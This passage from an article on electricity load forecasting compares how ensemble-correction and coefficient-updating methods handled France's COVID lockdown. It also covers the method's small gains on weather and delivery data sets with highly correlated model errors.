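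Information about the lockdown itself made a much bigger difference. When Wang and colleagues gave TabICL a daily index of how strict the government's restrictions were, its lockdown error fell to 1,133 MW and its overall error to 723.4 MW. Adding these forecasts to both layers of their own method reduced its overall RMSE from 655.8 to 601.9 MW, which suggests that correcting past errors and using information about the cause of a change complement each other.

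For the same lockdown, Obst and colleagues updated the forecasting model's coefficients. Wang and colleagues instead correct the forecasts of their seven models and leave the models unchanged. Their method is easier to add to an existing system because it needs only the models' forecasts, not their coefficients.

Italy's load fell before France's because its lockdown began earlier. A French forecaster therefore had some warning of how large the drop might be and could have made the coefficients more responsive before the first large errors.

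### Where the gains are small

All the methods in the French study used the actual temperature for the day being forecast. This keeps the comparison fair, but the errors would be larger with real weather forecasts. The ranking could also change, because errors in the weather forecasts would add noise that methods with a short memory follow more closely. The study also covers only one country, one forecast horizon and one major break.

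Wang and colleagues repeated the test on two data sets from other fields: weather station temperatures and food delivery times. They kept the same forgetting factors and used four models instead of seven. Compared with weighting the original models by past errors, the full method reduced the RMSE by only 0.30% and 0.24%.

They attribute this to how similar the models' errors were. The average correlation between the errors of two models was 0.97 for the weather data and 0.98 for the delivery times, compared with 0.43 for French load. If all the models make the same mistake at the same time, a regression on their forecasts can correct a lasting bias but little else. Deliberately using a poorly tuned model didn't help, because its errors were still very similar to the others'.

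Wang and colleagues suggest checking these correlations on past data before using the method. They expect little gain when the correlations are above 0.95, but a larger gain is plausible below 0.7, especially if the relationship is also changing. These thresholds are based on only three data sets. The French data had both the most varied models and by far the largest break, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed to the difference in gains.
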